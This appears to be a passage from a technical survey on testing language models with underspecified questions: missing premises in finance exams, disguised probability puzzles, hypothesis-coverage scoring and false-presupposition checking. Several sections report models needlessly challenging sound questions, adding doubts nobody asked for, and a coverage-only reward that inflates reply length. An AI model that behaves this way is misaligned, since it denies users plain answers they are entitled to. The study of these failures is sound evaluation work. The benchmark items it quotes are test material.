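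*RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of test with finance questions in the style of professional exams. It removed a premise that the answer depended on, such as the accounting standard or the valuation method, and tested 15 models in English and Chinese. The models included GPT-5.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.5, DeepSeek-R1 and several trained for finance.

Higher accuracy on the altered questions doesn't show that a model noticed the missing premises. Each question still had one option marked as correct, although the remaining facts no longer justified it, so a model scored a point by guessing the same assumption as the question's writer. On the English questions, the accuracy of all five general-purpose models rose by 8 to 13 percentage points after the premises were removed. On the Chinese questions, it rose for three models and fell for two, with GPT-5.1-mini losing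 12 points.

Dai and colleagues then replaced the option marked correct with "none of the above". The average accuracy of the general-purpose models fell from 88% to 66% in English and from 81% to 40% in Chinese. The models often chose an unjustified answer when "none of the above" was the only defensible one.

A model can also choose "none of the above" without noticing that a premise is missing. It might silently make the usual assumption, calculate the answer that the researchers had removed, and not find it in the list. The researchers therefore checked whether eight of the models identified the missing premise in their explanations.

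| Model | Chose "none of the above" (English) | Identified the missing premise (English) | Chose "none of the above" (Chinese) | Identified the missing premise (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1-7B | 84.5% | 42.5% | 77.7% | 41.1% |
| DianJin-R1-32B | 88.3% | 29.2% | 77.7% | 5.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.1% | 20.7% | 84.6% | 1.1% |
| XuanYuan3-70B | 84.7% | 8.4% | 61.7% | 5.1% |

GPT-OSS-120B scored highest for its choices but could rarely explain them. Fin-R1-7B, a much smaller model trained to reason about finance, identified the missing premise about twice as often in English and far more often in Chinese. A test should therefore give full credit only when the reply names what is missing. That rule also works for clarifying questions, since "Could you tell me more?" doesn't show that the model has identified what is missing.

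### Reading a process that the question states

A model can also fail when nothing is missing, because it doesn't use the process the question describes. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models, with and without explicit reasoning, on 50 standard probability exercises from a university textbook and 20 problems whose intuitive answer is wrong. The models were Grok 4, Mistral Large 3, Gemini 3.1, ChatGPT 5.4 and four Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5, Kimi 2.5 and Qwen 3.5).

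Average accuracy was 0.96 on the standard exercises but only 0.59 on the counterintuitive ones. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning scored highest on the counterintuitive set, at 0.84. Reasoning helped nearly every model on these problems, but it tended to reduce abstention in the tests of missing information. The models and questions differ, so the contrast is only suggestive, but working carefully through the facts in a question is a different task from checking whether they are sufficient.

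The researchers also compared famous puzzles with disguised versions that told a different story. The models were almost perfect on most of the originals, but their performance fell by an average of over 20% on the disguised versions. The true effect of the disguise may be larger, because some of the stronger models recognized the original puzzle anyway.

One disguised problem is a version of Monty Hall in which the usual advice to switch is wrong. Two of the three doors hide sheep and the third hides a car. You want the "golden" sheep, because its billionaire owner will pay a great deal to get it back. The host knows where the car is but can't tell the sheep apart. You pick a door. The host then opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both of the others do, and you see the ordinary sheep. Should you switch?

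Before the host does anything, your door is equally likely to hide the golden sheep, the ordinary sheep or the car.

| Behind your door | Starting probability | Chance that the host shows the ordinary sheep | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

If you have the golden sheep, the other doors hide the ordinary sheep and the car, so the host has to show you the ordinary sheep. If you have the ordinary sheep, he has to show you the golden one. If you have the car, he picks one of the two sheep at random. The probability that he shows you the ordinary sheep is therefore (1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 1/2. Once he has shown it, the probability that your door hides the golden sheep is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3. Staying is better, because switching wins only if you have the car, which has a probability of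 1/3.

In the standard game, the host deliberately avoids revealing the prize. Here he doesn't know which sheep you want, so he could easily have revealed it. Since he didn't, it is more likely to be behind your own door. Several models still advised switching, apparently because they recognized the puzzle and repeated its well-known answer.

This mistake doesn't show that a model overlooks missing information, because the problem states how the host chooses a door. The model only had to use that description. (The problem does omit whether the host makes the offer to every contestant, but a model that replied "switch" was hardly objecting to that.)

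Two of the other counterintuitive problems do have a hidden assumption. *Counterintuitive Problems in Discrete Probability* (2026), by Avena, Bet and Busoni, gives the full set with solutions. In one problem, a greenhouse has 51 petunias and 50 orchids. A thief takes two plants at random and puts them in a bag, and Bob "saw that one of the two plants was a petunia". How likely is it that both are petunias?

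The official answer is 1/2, which is correct if Bob saw one of the plants at random. If he would have noticed a petunia whenever there was one, the answer is 1/3. A mixed pair is twice as likely as two petunias, so this puzzle is equivalent to the two-child problem.

In the other problem, two coins picked at random from 12, three of which are new, have fallen on the ground. A passer-by says that at least one new coin is showing heads. The official answer gives the chance that both show heads as 10/21, which assumes that he would say this whenever it was true. If he had instead picked one of the two coins at random and described it, the answer would be 1/2.

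The first solution thus assumes a random glimpse, while the second assumes a report of anything that qualifies. The wording gives some support to each choice, but a model that applied either assumption to both problems would get one wrong. These are only two of the 20 problems, so they could account for at most 0.10 of the 0.41 gap between the average and a perfect score. They are still poor items for a benchmark that accepts only a number, because a model can't show that it noticed the ambiguity.

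With a little rewriting, the greenhouse problem can test both skills. As an illustration, a developer could pose it in three versions:

| What Bob learns | Good reply |
|---|---|
| Bob asks the thief whether the bag contains at least one petunia, and the thief truthfully says yes. | 1/3 |
| Bob pulls one plant out of the bag at random and sees that it is a petunia. | 1/2 |
| Bob knows that at least one of the plants is a petunia. | 1/3 or 1/2 depending on how he knows, or a question about how he knows |

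A model that answers "1/3" to all three questions is ignoring the process even when it is stated, and needs help with probability first. A model that gets the first two right but gives only a number for the third can use a stated process but hasn't noticed, or hasn't mentioned, that the third question leaves it out. Zhang and Coston's study of prediction code found a similar gap between applying a method and seeing the need for it.

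## Testing whether models can list the possible explanations

A model that notices an unstated process still has to work out what the process could have been. "It depends on how you learned this" is a correct reply to the two-child question, but it leaves the user to work out that one process gives 1/3 and another gives 1/2. A test that checks only whether the model notices the unstated process would give this reply full marks.

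In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) measured the gap between noticing and listing with requests for figures from a database. One request was for films' average rental price per day. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Averaging the daily prices, $3 and $1, gives $2.00, but dividing the average price by the average rental period gives $1.50. They used 204 sets of three requests. In each set, one request left a choice like this open and the other two each specified an interpretation. The prompt told the models to state important assumptions and to also answer under any other reasonable interpretation.

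The models could usually compute the answers under both interpretations when asked. In the sets where they did, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave both answers to the open request 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%. When a model could compute both answers and pointed out the choice of interpretation, it still gave only one answer in 10% to 65% of cases, depending on the model.

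The hardest choices to spot were those the wording didn't hint at. For example, some requests didn't specify whether to return one or all of the rows that tied for a place in the results. Sonnet gave both answers in only one of 22 such sets. An unstated generating process is just as easy to miss.

### HypoSpace

To measure coverage, the share of valid alternatives that a model lists, a developer needs to know all of them. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HypoSpace*, used three kinds of puzzle for which a program can list every valid hypothesis:

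- **Causes.** The model learns which parts of a system respond when someone disturbs each part, and draws arrows to show what affects what.
- **Blocks.** The model sees a pile of blocks from above and proposes how they are stacked.
- **Formulas.** The model learns which combinations of two parental traits produce a trait in the offspring, and proposes a logical rule.

For example, suppose disturbing A affects B and C, disturbing B affects only C, and disturbing C affects nothing else. A chain from A to B to C fits these facts. So does the same chain with an extra arrow from A to C.

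The test has four steps:

1. A program lists every hypothesis that fits the observations.
2. The model proposes one hypothesis at a time, usually as many times as there are valid hypotheses.
3. The program checks whether each proposal fits the observations and whether it repeats an earlier one.
4. The program calculates validity (the share of proposals that fit), uniqueness (the share that aren't repeats) and recovery, which is the same as coverage.

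Suppose there are ten valid hypotheses and the model makes ten proposals. Nine fit the observations, but four of those nine are repeats. Validity is then 90%, uniqueness is 60% and coverage is 50%.

Chen and colleagues call the proposals independent samples, but in their formulas the model also sees its earlier proposals. The highest scores would be almost impossible with independent samples, since even a model that chose evenly among 160 hypotheses would find only about 63% of them in 160 tries.

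The table gives validity, then coverage, for the three strongest models.

| Puzzle | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes, six parts | 100% / 99% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 100% |
| Causes, 160 valid hypotheses | 100% / 71% | 100% / 72% | 100% / 58% |
| Blocks, 27 valid hypotheses | 100% / 99% | 100% / 95% | 100% / 100% |
| Blocks, 125 valid hypotheses | 100% / 75% | 100% / 65% | 100% / 79% |
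| Formulas, easiest level | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 89% / 89% |
| Formulas, hardest level | 65% / 48% | 52% / 47% | 41% / 37% |

When there were 160 valid hypotheses, everything GPT-5 proposed was correct, but it missed about 46 of the 160 because it kept repeating itself. On the hardest formulas, models also proposed rules that didn't fit. Asking for three times as many proposals on those formulas lowered coverage by 1 point for GPT-4o and 10 points for Gemini, and raised it by 2 points for Claude Opus 4.

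The models tended to give simple hypotheses. At the hardest level, none of the seven models found any valid formula with four or five logical operators. Chen and colleagues then asked for formulas of each complexity in turn, which raised coverage for four models but lowered it for three. They used the answer key to decide how many formulas of each complexity to request, which a developer can't do with a real question.

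A model's claim to have finished listing explanations is poor evidence that it has found them all. In one puzzle with 40 valid formulas, GPT-4o claimed to have covered the possibilities after finding nine. Grok-4 stopped at 22 and Gemini at 23 because they considered that enough.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and few everyday questions have 160 plausible explanations. But HypoSpace is easier than listing generating processes in one respect, because its instructions define what counts as a hypothesis and the model only has to search. With the two-child question, a model has to recognize without being prompted that it should consider how someone chose which child to mention.

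### When every sample agrees

Some methods for detecting an underspecified question ask a model the question several times and look for disagreement. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this idea on versions of 378 short Python tasks that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote up to 25 programs per task, and Richter and Papadakis ran the programs on the same inputs to see whether they behaved differently.

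All 25 programs behaved the same way in 23.8% to 61.6% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of defect. The lowest figure was Qwen3's on ambiguous tasks and the highest was Claude's on contradictory ones.

The models often agreed on an interpretation the task's author hadn't intended. One original task asked for the maximum value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude consistently returned the largest number, whole or decimal, but the author's tests expected the largest whole number. With ten samples per task, the models agreed on a program that failed the author's tests in 23% to 55% of the altered tasks, compared with 10% to 16% of the originals. Some of those programs may have been reasonable readings of the altered wording, but a user who meant something else would have had no warning.

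Agreement among samples is a poor sign that a question is complete, because it can also occur when the model strongly favors one interpretation. Suppose a model answers the two-child question with 1/3 in 98% of samples and 1/2 in the other 2%. The chance that 25 independent samples all give 1/3 is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. Richter and Papadakis calculate that it would take about 300 identical samples to be 95% confident that any other behavior has less than a 1% chance of appearing. Even then, the samples would show only how the model tends to respond, and more sampling would not reveal a possible process that the model never generates.

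Disagreement is still useful evidence. Claude's programs disagreed nearly three times as much on altered tasks as on the originals. But a system that asks a clarifying question only when sampled programs disagree will fail to ask in many cases where it should. In a simulation with GPT-4.1-mini, such a system returned a wrong program without asking a question in 23% to 50% of the altered tasks.

Measures of a model's uncertainty can fail in the same way. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found lower uncertainty scores for ambiguous questions than for questions that models simply got wrong.

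Asking a model for alternatives works better than sampling it repeatedly. In the database study, Xu and colleagues drew five samples per request without asking for explanations, and no model produced both interpretations in more than 14 of the 55 sets of samples. When the prompt asked for assumptions and alternatives, a single reply from Sonnet contained both interpretations for 34 of the 55 requests.

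### How people and models interpret the same question

Models can also cover more interpretations than people do. *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed* (Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) studied 500 exchanges from a Reddit forum where people ask questions about anything. GPT-4o and a smaller Google model, Gemma, listed possible interpretations of each question. Another model then checked which interpretations each human answer addressed, and did the same for replies of up to five sentences from 12 language models.

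The average human answer addressed 44% of the listed interpretations, while the average model answer addressed 77%. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because models wrote the list and one of them, GPT-4o, was also among the 12 tested.

The models covered a broad range of interpretations but didn't always understand what the person wanted. Even when people mostly agreed on one interpretation, the models often settled on a different one or were split among several. For example, most people took "Why can't I get drunk?" to be about whether the asker was drinking in a way that doesn't cause intoxication, but the models discussed the legal drinking age and medicines that interact with alcohol.

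The contrast with the programming study arises partly because a paragraph can touch on several interpretations, while a program has to do one thing. A reply also counted as addressing an interpretation if it merely contained relevant information, so it could score well without telling the reader that the question had more than one meaning. A test of whether models can list generating processes should therefore require the reply to name each process and give the corresponding answer.

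### Scoring a list of processes

For example, a test could ask for the chance that switching wins in the Monty Hall problem, with a reference set containing three of the hosts described earlier. The standard host always shows a goat, always offers the switch and has no preference between doors, so the chance is 2/3. The second host opens a door at random, which makes it 1/2. The third offers the switch only to contestants who picked the car, so the chance is 0.

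A short reply lists the standard host and the one who makes the offer only to contestants who picked the car, with the correct answers. A longer reply has six entries:

| Entry in the longer reply | Verdict |
|---|---|
| He always shows a goat and offers the switch, and has no favorite door: 2/3 | Matches the standard host |
| He knows where the car is, always avoids it, always offers the switch and is fair between doors: 2/3 | Repeats the entry above |
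| He opens another door at random and offers the switch if it hides a goat: 1/2 | Matches the random host |
| He opens the door with the car by mistake: 0 | Contradicts the question |
| You picked door 1 because it is your lucky number: 1/3 | Irrelevant, and the answer is wrong |
| The show is on live television: 2/3 | Irrelevant |

Each entry can match only one process, and each process only one entry. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, use the same rule to stop a model from earning credit for repeating itself. Coverage (C) is the number of matches divided by the number of processes in the reference set. Precision (P) is the number of matches divided by the number of entries in the reply. A common way to combine them is

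F = 2PC / (P + C),

which is high only when both are high.

| Reply | Entries | Matches | Coverage | Precision | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Long | 6 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

A reward for length would favor the long reply, though it covers no more than the short one. Rewarding coverage alone would give them equal scores, so the model would not be penalized for adding more guesses.

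In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a reward only for coverage, meaning how many points its reply included from a rubric for each medical question. Coverage rose from 23% to 36%, but the replies became nearly four times as long. Precision, the share of statements that were both necessary and correct, fell from 47% to 26%, and a model judge preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's only 3% of the time. When the reward was F instead, coverage was 33%, precision was 53%, and the judge preferred the trained model's replies 68% of the time.

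Telling a model to be complete may not help either. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) tested how well five models explained events in motor races from data. When the prompt asked for every fact the data supported, average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

F has a weakness of its own. A reply that gives only the standard host and 2/3 has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/3, so it scores 0.50, more than the long reply. A developer who considers a missed process worse than a useless entry can give coverage more weight:

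F = (1 + β²)PC / (β²P + C), with β greater than 1.

With β = 2, the long reply scores 0.56 and the single answer 0.38. But putting more weight on coverage doesn't always help in training. Ryu and colleagues got lower coverage and lower precision with β = 2 than with β = 1.25.

The test also needs a control question that states the host's habits, so that only one process is possible. Saparina and Lapata reward coverage on ambiguous questions and precision on clear ones. With this training, a small model's coverage of ambiguous questions about short passages rose from 62% to 78%. But its precision on the clear questions stayed at 41%, so most of the answers it listed were still wrong or unnecessary. Rewarding precision doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it, so the control questions belong in the final test as well as in training.

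### When no complete list exists

HypoSpace can measure coverage exactly because a program lists every valid hypothesis, but real questions have no such list. Even the Monty Hall reference set leaves out a host who offers the switch only to contestants who picked a goat, where switching always wins. A reply that included this host would get a lower precision score even though the entry is correct.

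Tests of medical diagnosis have the same problem. *EarlyDx* (2026) compared models' lists of diagnoses for emergency patients with the diagnoses that hospitals later recorded for billing. An experienced clinician had a precision of only 0.20. The clinician listed 2.6 diagnoses per visit on average, while the records had about 1.4 because they omitted any diagnosis that doctors had considered and ruled out.

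Lists that experts write for this purpose are better. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) used physicians' lists of possible diagnoses for 302 published cases. It converted each diagnosis to a standard medical code so that different names for the same disease would match. It also allowed the model at most seven entries, which limits padding.

Even a careful list will have gaps. Srikanth and colleagues asked a team of students to list interpretations of 30 of the Reddit questions, and the model-written lists contained 78% of the students' interpretations. Two annotators judged 76% of a sample of model-written interpretations to be sound. One person who had asked about the resting position of the tongue was pleased with an answer that related it to the speaker's native language, a connection that wasn't on the list.

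Gaps in the reference set do less harm if the grader checks each unmatched entry before counting it as an error. The entry should fit the facts, be plausible and change the answer. In Monty Hall, a program can check the arithmetic by playing many games under the proposed rule and keeping those in which the host opens door 3, shows a goat and offers the switch. A person still has to judge whether the rule is plausible. If the entry passes, the grader can add it to the reference set and rescore all the replies.

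*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses the number of theorems a model has produced only once or twice to roughly estimate how many more it could produce. If many have appeared only once, there are probably more to come. But the method estimates only what the model would eventually list, which may leave out explanations that belong on a complete list. If a model gives the same process 25 times, for example, nothing has appeared only once, so the method gives no indication that anything is missing.

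Another solution is to group processes by the answers they lead to. The HypoSpace puzzle with 40 valid formulas gave the result for one of the four combinations of two yes-or-no traits. The other three results can each be yes or no, so the 40 formulas make at most eight different sets of predictions. GPT-4o's nine formulas may therefore have covered more than 9/40 of the possible predictions.

The host in the Monty Hall problem could be following infinitely many rules, but if switching has no penalty, there are only three possible conclusions: switch, stay, or it makes no difference. A grader can check whether a reply gives a plausible rule for each conclusion without having a complete list of rules. If the user wants a probability, one formula can cover many rules. For example, if the host always reveals a goat and offers the switch but may favor one door, switching wins with probability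 1/(1 + q), where q is the chance that he opens the door he did when both unchosen doors hide goats.

However, grouping interpretations by answer can hide differences that matter. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Answers to Interpretations* that different interpretations can share an answer. The tallest building in the world may be the same whether you measure to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, but the difference could matter in a follow-up question. In Monty Hall, the odds can be even if the host opens a door at random, or if he deliberately shows a goat but doesn't offer everyone the switch. A user who knows that the host never reveals the car might read "1/2 if he opens a door at random" and wrongly rule out 1/2.

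A model's mistakes can also hide a difference between processes. If it wrongly calculates 2/3 for the random host, the same answer as for the standard one, grouping by its answers would merge two processes that should be separate. The grader should therefore match the processes first, then group them by the correct answers in the reference set.

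## Checking a question's presuppositions without rejecting true ones

Before a model lists the ways something could have happened, it has to check whether it happened. The question "When did Marie Curie discover uranium?" falsely presupposes that she discovered it, so the model should correct that instead of listing possible processes. But a model that has learned to look for false presuppositions may also "correct" true ones. Since most real questions have no false presuppositions, these false alarms can outnumber the useful corrections.

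### Extract, check, then answer or correct

The usual method has three steps, which Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021), in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, proposed for question-answering systems:

1. Extract what the question takes for granted, and write each item as a statement.
2. Check each statement against evidence.
3. Answer the question if every statement holds. If one doesn't, explain which one and why.

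Certain words and phrases signal many presuppositions. "When did it happen?" presupposes that it happened, and "Fred's sister" presupposes that Fred has a sister. Kim and colleagues wrote rules to turn such phrases into statements. Of 162 statements they checked by hand, 83% were valid. The failures included "Bachelor has degree", from the phrase "Bachelor's degree".

For the uranium question, the first step produces "Marie Curie discovered uranium". An encyclopedia is enough to show that this is false. Kim and colleagues report that in January 2021 the search engine Bing answered the question with "1896", the year Henri Becquerel discovered that uranium is radioactive. A good reply would be "She didn't. Martin Klaproth discovered uranium in 1789. Marie and Pierre Curie discovered polonium and radium in 1898."

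In a harder case, suppose a shop owner asks, "Of the 400 customers who answered our survey, 240 like the new design. How likely is a random customer to like it?" The obvious answer is 60%. Extraction should produce three statements: 400 customers answered, 240 of them like the design, and those 400 resemble a random sample of all the customers. The owner supplied the first two but not the third, and the figures can't answer the question without it.

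An encyclopedia won't show whether the sample was random. The owner may have picked 400 names at random and heard back from all of them, or emailed 2,000 customers and heard from the 400 who cared most. In the second case, the share of those 2,000 who like the design could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 1,600 do, to 92%, if they all do.

The presupposition that the sample is random could be true or false, so telling the owner it's false would be as unfounded as answering "60%" without comment. A better reply states the assumption: "60%, if you chose the 400 at random and nearly everyone you asked replied. If customers decided for themselves whether to respond, the true figure could be very different."

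Kim and colleagues' system checked each question against a single Wikipedia article. A presupposition missing from that article may still be true, so the system explained that it "could not verify" the presupposition instead of calling it false. A checker that can label statements only "true" or "false" can't support that reply. Five people compared possible replies to 100 unanswerable questions, and they tended to prefer replies that named the unverified presupposition over those that said only that the question was unanswerable.

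Small error rates in the second step also add up. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true statements, and its errors are independent, it will raise a false alarm on 14% of questions that have three true presuppositions.

### Why models go along with false presuppositions

Part of the explanation comes from pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) describes a presupposition as something a speaker expects to be common ground, meaning knowledge both sides already share. The speaker treats it as settled and asks about something else. The easiest response is to accept the presupposition, which linguists call accommodation, and answer the question. If a colleague says "I have to pick up my sister", you accept that she has a sister without asking for proof.

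Accommodation keeps conversations moving and is usually harmless, because people tend to know their own circumstances. But it is dangerous when they are wrong about something important. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user whose mother has advanced lymphoma. The mother's companions have told her that she will get no treatment at this stage, and the user asks what to expect. The model described palliative care and didn't mention that advanced lymphoma is sometimes curable.

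People counter this habit with epistemic vigilance. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and Oktar, 2025) describes this as the capacity to track the processes behind what others communicate. For instance, people give a claim less weight when they know it comes from a salesman. The two-child problem requires much the same skill, since the listener has to ask why the speaker mentioned a boy.

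Models readily accept false presuppositions. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* tested GPT-4o and two smaller models on political claims presented as given, and all three had trouble recognizing the false ones. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) gave 120 real questions with false presuppositions to Llama-3.1-8B, which explicitly challenged none of the presuppositions.

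It is much easier to make a model challenge presuppositions than to make it challenge only the false ones. When Wagner told Llama to point out any false assumption, it challenged 74% of the false presuppositions but also objected to 57% of 120 questions that had none. In one case it wrongly claimed that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic". Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of the questions with false presuppositions and 78% of those without. Wagner concludes that the instruction made the models more likely to object without helping them tell which presuppositions were false.

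### Catching more false presuppositions and rejecting more true ones

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) measured this trade-off across many methods in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. Each of their four test sets contained both sound questions and questions with false presuppositions.

| Test set | Where the questions come from | Example of a false presupposition |
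|---|---|---|
| (QA)² | Search-engine queries | The Titanic came from a shipyard in Southampton (it was in Belfast) |
| CREPE | A Reddit forum for simple explanations | Power plants store electric current |
| Syn-QA² | Facts from the Wikidata database, with a name swapped to make the false version | Anne Frank was Goethe's mother |
| Cancer-Myth | Questions that models wrote from common myths about cancer and physicians checked | Surgery is the only treatment for a type of bladder cancer |

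These sets don't show how common false presuppositions are in general. Zhu and colleagues built Cancer-Myth from questions that models had answered badly, so low scores on it partly reflect how they chose the questions. CREPE uses more natural questions from an online forum. Yu and colleagues found false presuppositions in about 25% of them, using the forum's most popular replies as a guide, but annotators sometimes disagreed about what a question took for granted. For example, someone who asks how executives can sit on several company boards may or may not believe that boards handle daily business.

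Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash and four smaller open-weight models. They asked the model to look for errors before answering in some methods and to follow the extract-and-check steps in others. They also tried prompts tuned by another program, further training, and switching off parts of a model that earlier work had linked to such errors. A model judge scored each reply from 1 to 5. A 5 required a clear and correct explanation of the error if the question had a false presupposition, or an ordinary answer with no needless doubts if the question was sound.

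The table shows how often Gemini 3 Flash got a 5 on Cancer-Myth, with 100 test questions of each kind and no outside evidence.

| Method | False presuppositions | True presuppositions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 29% | 100% |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 96% |
| Instruction to point out any errors | 54% | 55% |
| Extract and check | 57% | 63% |
| Turn the question into a statement, then extract and check | 84% | 53% |
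| Extract, then write feedback on the question | 87% | 55% |
| Ask whether anything is false, then answer accordingly | 92% | 5% |
| Prompt tuned only on false presuppositions | 97% | 21% |

Methods that corrected more false presuppositions tended to do worse on sound questions in almost every combination of model, test set and amount of evidence. The judge was Gemini 3 Flash itself. It did at least as well as graduate students in a comparison of human and model scores, but the comparison left out Cancer-Myth, which requires medical expertise.

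The two tuned prompts differ only in the questions used to tune them. Adding sound questions raised the score on true presuppositions from 21% to 96% but roughly halved the score on false ones. Zhu and colleagues report a similar trade-off on the project page for *Cancer-Myth*. A tuned prompt raised accuracy on false presuppositions to 80%, but it made models find false presuppositions in 41% of sound questions and lowered their scores on other medical tests by 10%.

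Training can make a model challenge more true presuppositions if the sound questions cover a different subject from the flawed ones. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on Cancer-Myth questions with false presuppositions, mixed with ordinary science questions. The model then challenged all 100 sound questions about cancer. Every cancer question in its training had contained an error, so it had probably learned to associate the subject with errors. When both kinds of training question came from CREPE, the model challenged only 5% of sound questions, but it fully corrected 13% of the false presuppositions, down from 20% before training.

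### What goes wrong in the checking step

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues gave models correct lists of presuppositions and asked only whether each was true, which removed errors from the extraction step. Gemini 3 Flash still rejected most of the true presuppositions in Cancer-Myth.

| Test set | Evidence | False presuppositions labeled false | True presuppositions labeled true |
|---|---|---|---|
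| Cancer-Myth | None | 93% | 33% |
| Cancer-Myth | Web search | 96% | 31% |
| Syn-QA² | None | 92% | 74% |
| Syn-QA² | Web search | 94% | 76% |

The open-weight models were usually worse. When given no evidence, Llama 3 8B accepted only 23% of the true presuppositions in Syn-QA², and with four relevant passages it accepted 44%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers reject any presupposition they can't prove. Like an abstention rate, a high score on false presuppositions therefore means little on its own.

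Better evidence might help. The researchers acknowledge that their retrieval searched only Wikipedia and the sources supplied with each test set, and that only Gemini could search the web. The open-weight models might have done better with web access too.

The Cancer-Myth figures may also overstate the gaps in the checker's knowledge. In one sound question, a husband reports that his pregnant wife's oncologist strongly recommended ending the pregnancy, and asks about surrogacy agencies. The annotated presupposition was that doctors recommend ending a pregnancy as part of breast cancer treatment. The checking prompt included this presupposition but not the question, and allowed only "true" or "false" as answers. The presupposition is doubtful as a general claim, but the husband was describing advice about one patient. A checker that was also given the question, and could answer "unknown",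 would have less reason to reject the presupposition.

Extracting presuppositions correctly probably matters too, at least for the errors that models miss. When Gemini was given the correct list of presuppositions, it labeled 93% of the false ones in Cancer-Myth as false. When it had to extract them itself, only 57% of its final replies fully corrected the error, and 41% ignored or repeated it. In many of those cases, it may never have extracted the false presupposition.

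### How much each kind of error matters

The value of stricter checking depends on how many questions contain a false presupposition. Wang and colleagues labeled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found false presuppositions in about 13%. With a sample this small, the true rate in WildChat could plausibly be from 8% to 21%. The two people who labeled each question agreed 85% of the time.

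The researchers contrast their 13% with 25% in CREPE and 21% in the study by Kim and colleagues. But the 21% is a share of only the unanswerable questions, which made up about half of that dataset, so it doesn't contradict the lower estimate.

They then combine a method's two average scores. If P is the share of questions with a false presupposition, F is the average score on those questions and T is the average score on sound ones, then

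weighted score = P × F + (1 − P) × T.

A hypothetical method that rarely questions the user might score 2.0 on questions with false presuppositions and 4.8 on questions with true ones, while another that checks everything might score 4.5 and 3.5.

| Share with a false presupposition | Rarely questions the user | Checks everything |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.44 | 3.63 |
| 25% | 4.10 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 3.40 | 4.00 |

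When 13% of questions have a false presupposition, for example, the first column is 0.13 × 2.0 + 0.87 × 4.8 = 4.44. The checking method gains 2.5 points on each question with a false presupposition and loses 1.3 on each sound question. If P is the share of questions with a false presupposition, the two methods break even when 2.5P = 1.3(1 − P), or at about 34%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that simply asking the question works best when false presuppositions occur at a realistic rate. On Cancer-Myth, however, the prompt tuned on both kinds of question did just as well. When Gemini had no outside evidence, the formula gives 4.65 for that prompt, 4.63 for the plain question and 3.80 for extract-and-check. On CREPE, the plain question has a clearer lead, 4.85 to 4.56.

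The researchers point out that the 13% may be too low for medicine or law, because people without training are more likely to be mistaken about these subjects. *What Patients Really Ask* (Xiong, Jia and Wong, 2026) found incorrect assumptions in a considerable portion of the patient questions it collected, and these questions tended to follow others with incorrect assumptions. If 30% of cancer questions had a false presupposition, the prompt tuned on both kinds would score higher than the plain question, 4.33 to 4.16. A developer therefore needs to estimate P for the intended users.

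The formula also gives a point the same value on every question. Needlessly doubting a surrogacy question is irritating and may be upsetting, but failing to correct the belief that advanced lymphoma is untreatable could lead to a death. In the hypothetical example, the checking method is better even at 13% if a point on a question with a false presupposition matters more than about 3.5 times as much as a point on a sound question.

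### Whether reasoning helps

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) compared models with reasoning turned up to the same models with it off or at a minimum. They used about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, and worded each in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim with citations. They counted a reply as accurate if it agreed with a true claim or disagreed with a false one.

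| Model | True claims, little or no reasoning | True claims, more reasoning | False claims, little or no reasoning | False claims, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64% | 75% | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 77% | 70% | 55% | 67% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 80% | 77% | 60% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 74% | 74% | 63% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 83% | 72% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 86% | 69% | 74% |

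Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims. They failed to challenge 37% to 70% when users demanded an article with citations. The Qwen models improved on false claims but got worse on true ones, the same trade-off that Wang and colleagues found. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. These were the models available in December 2025, and newer ones may do better.

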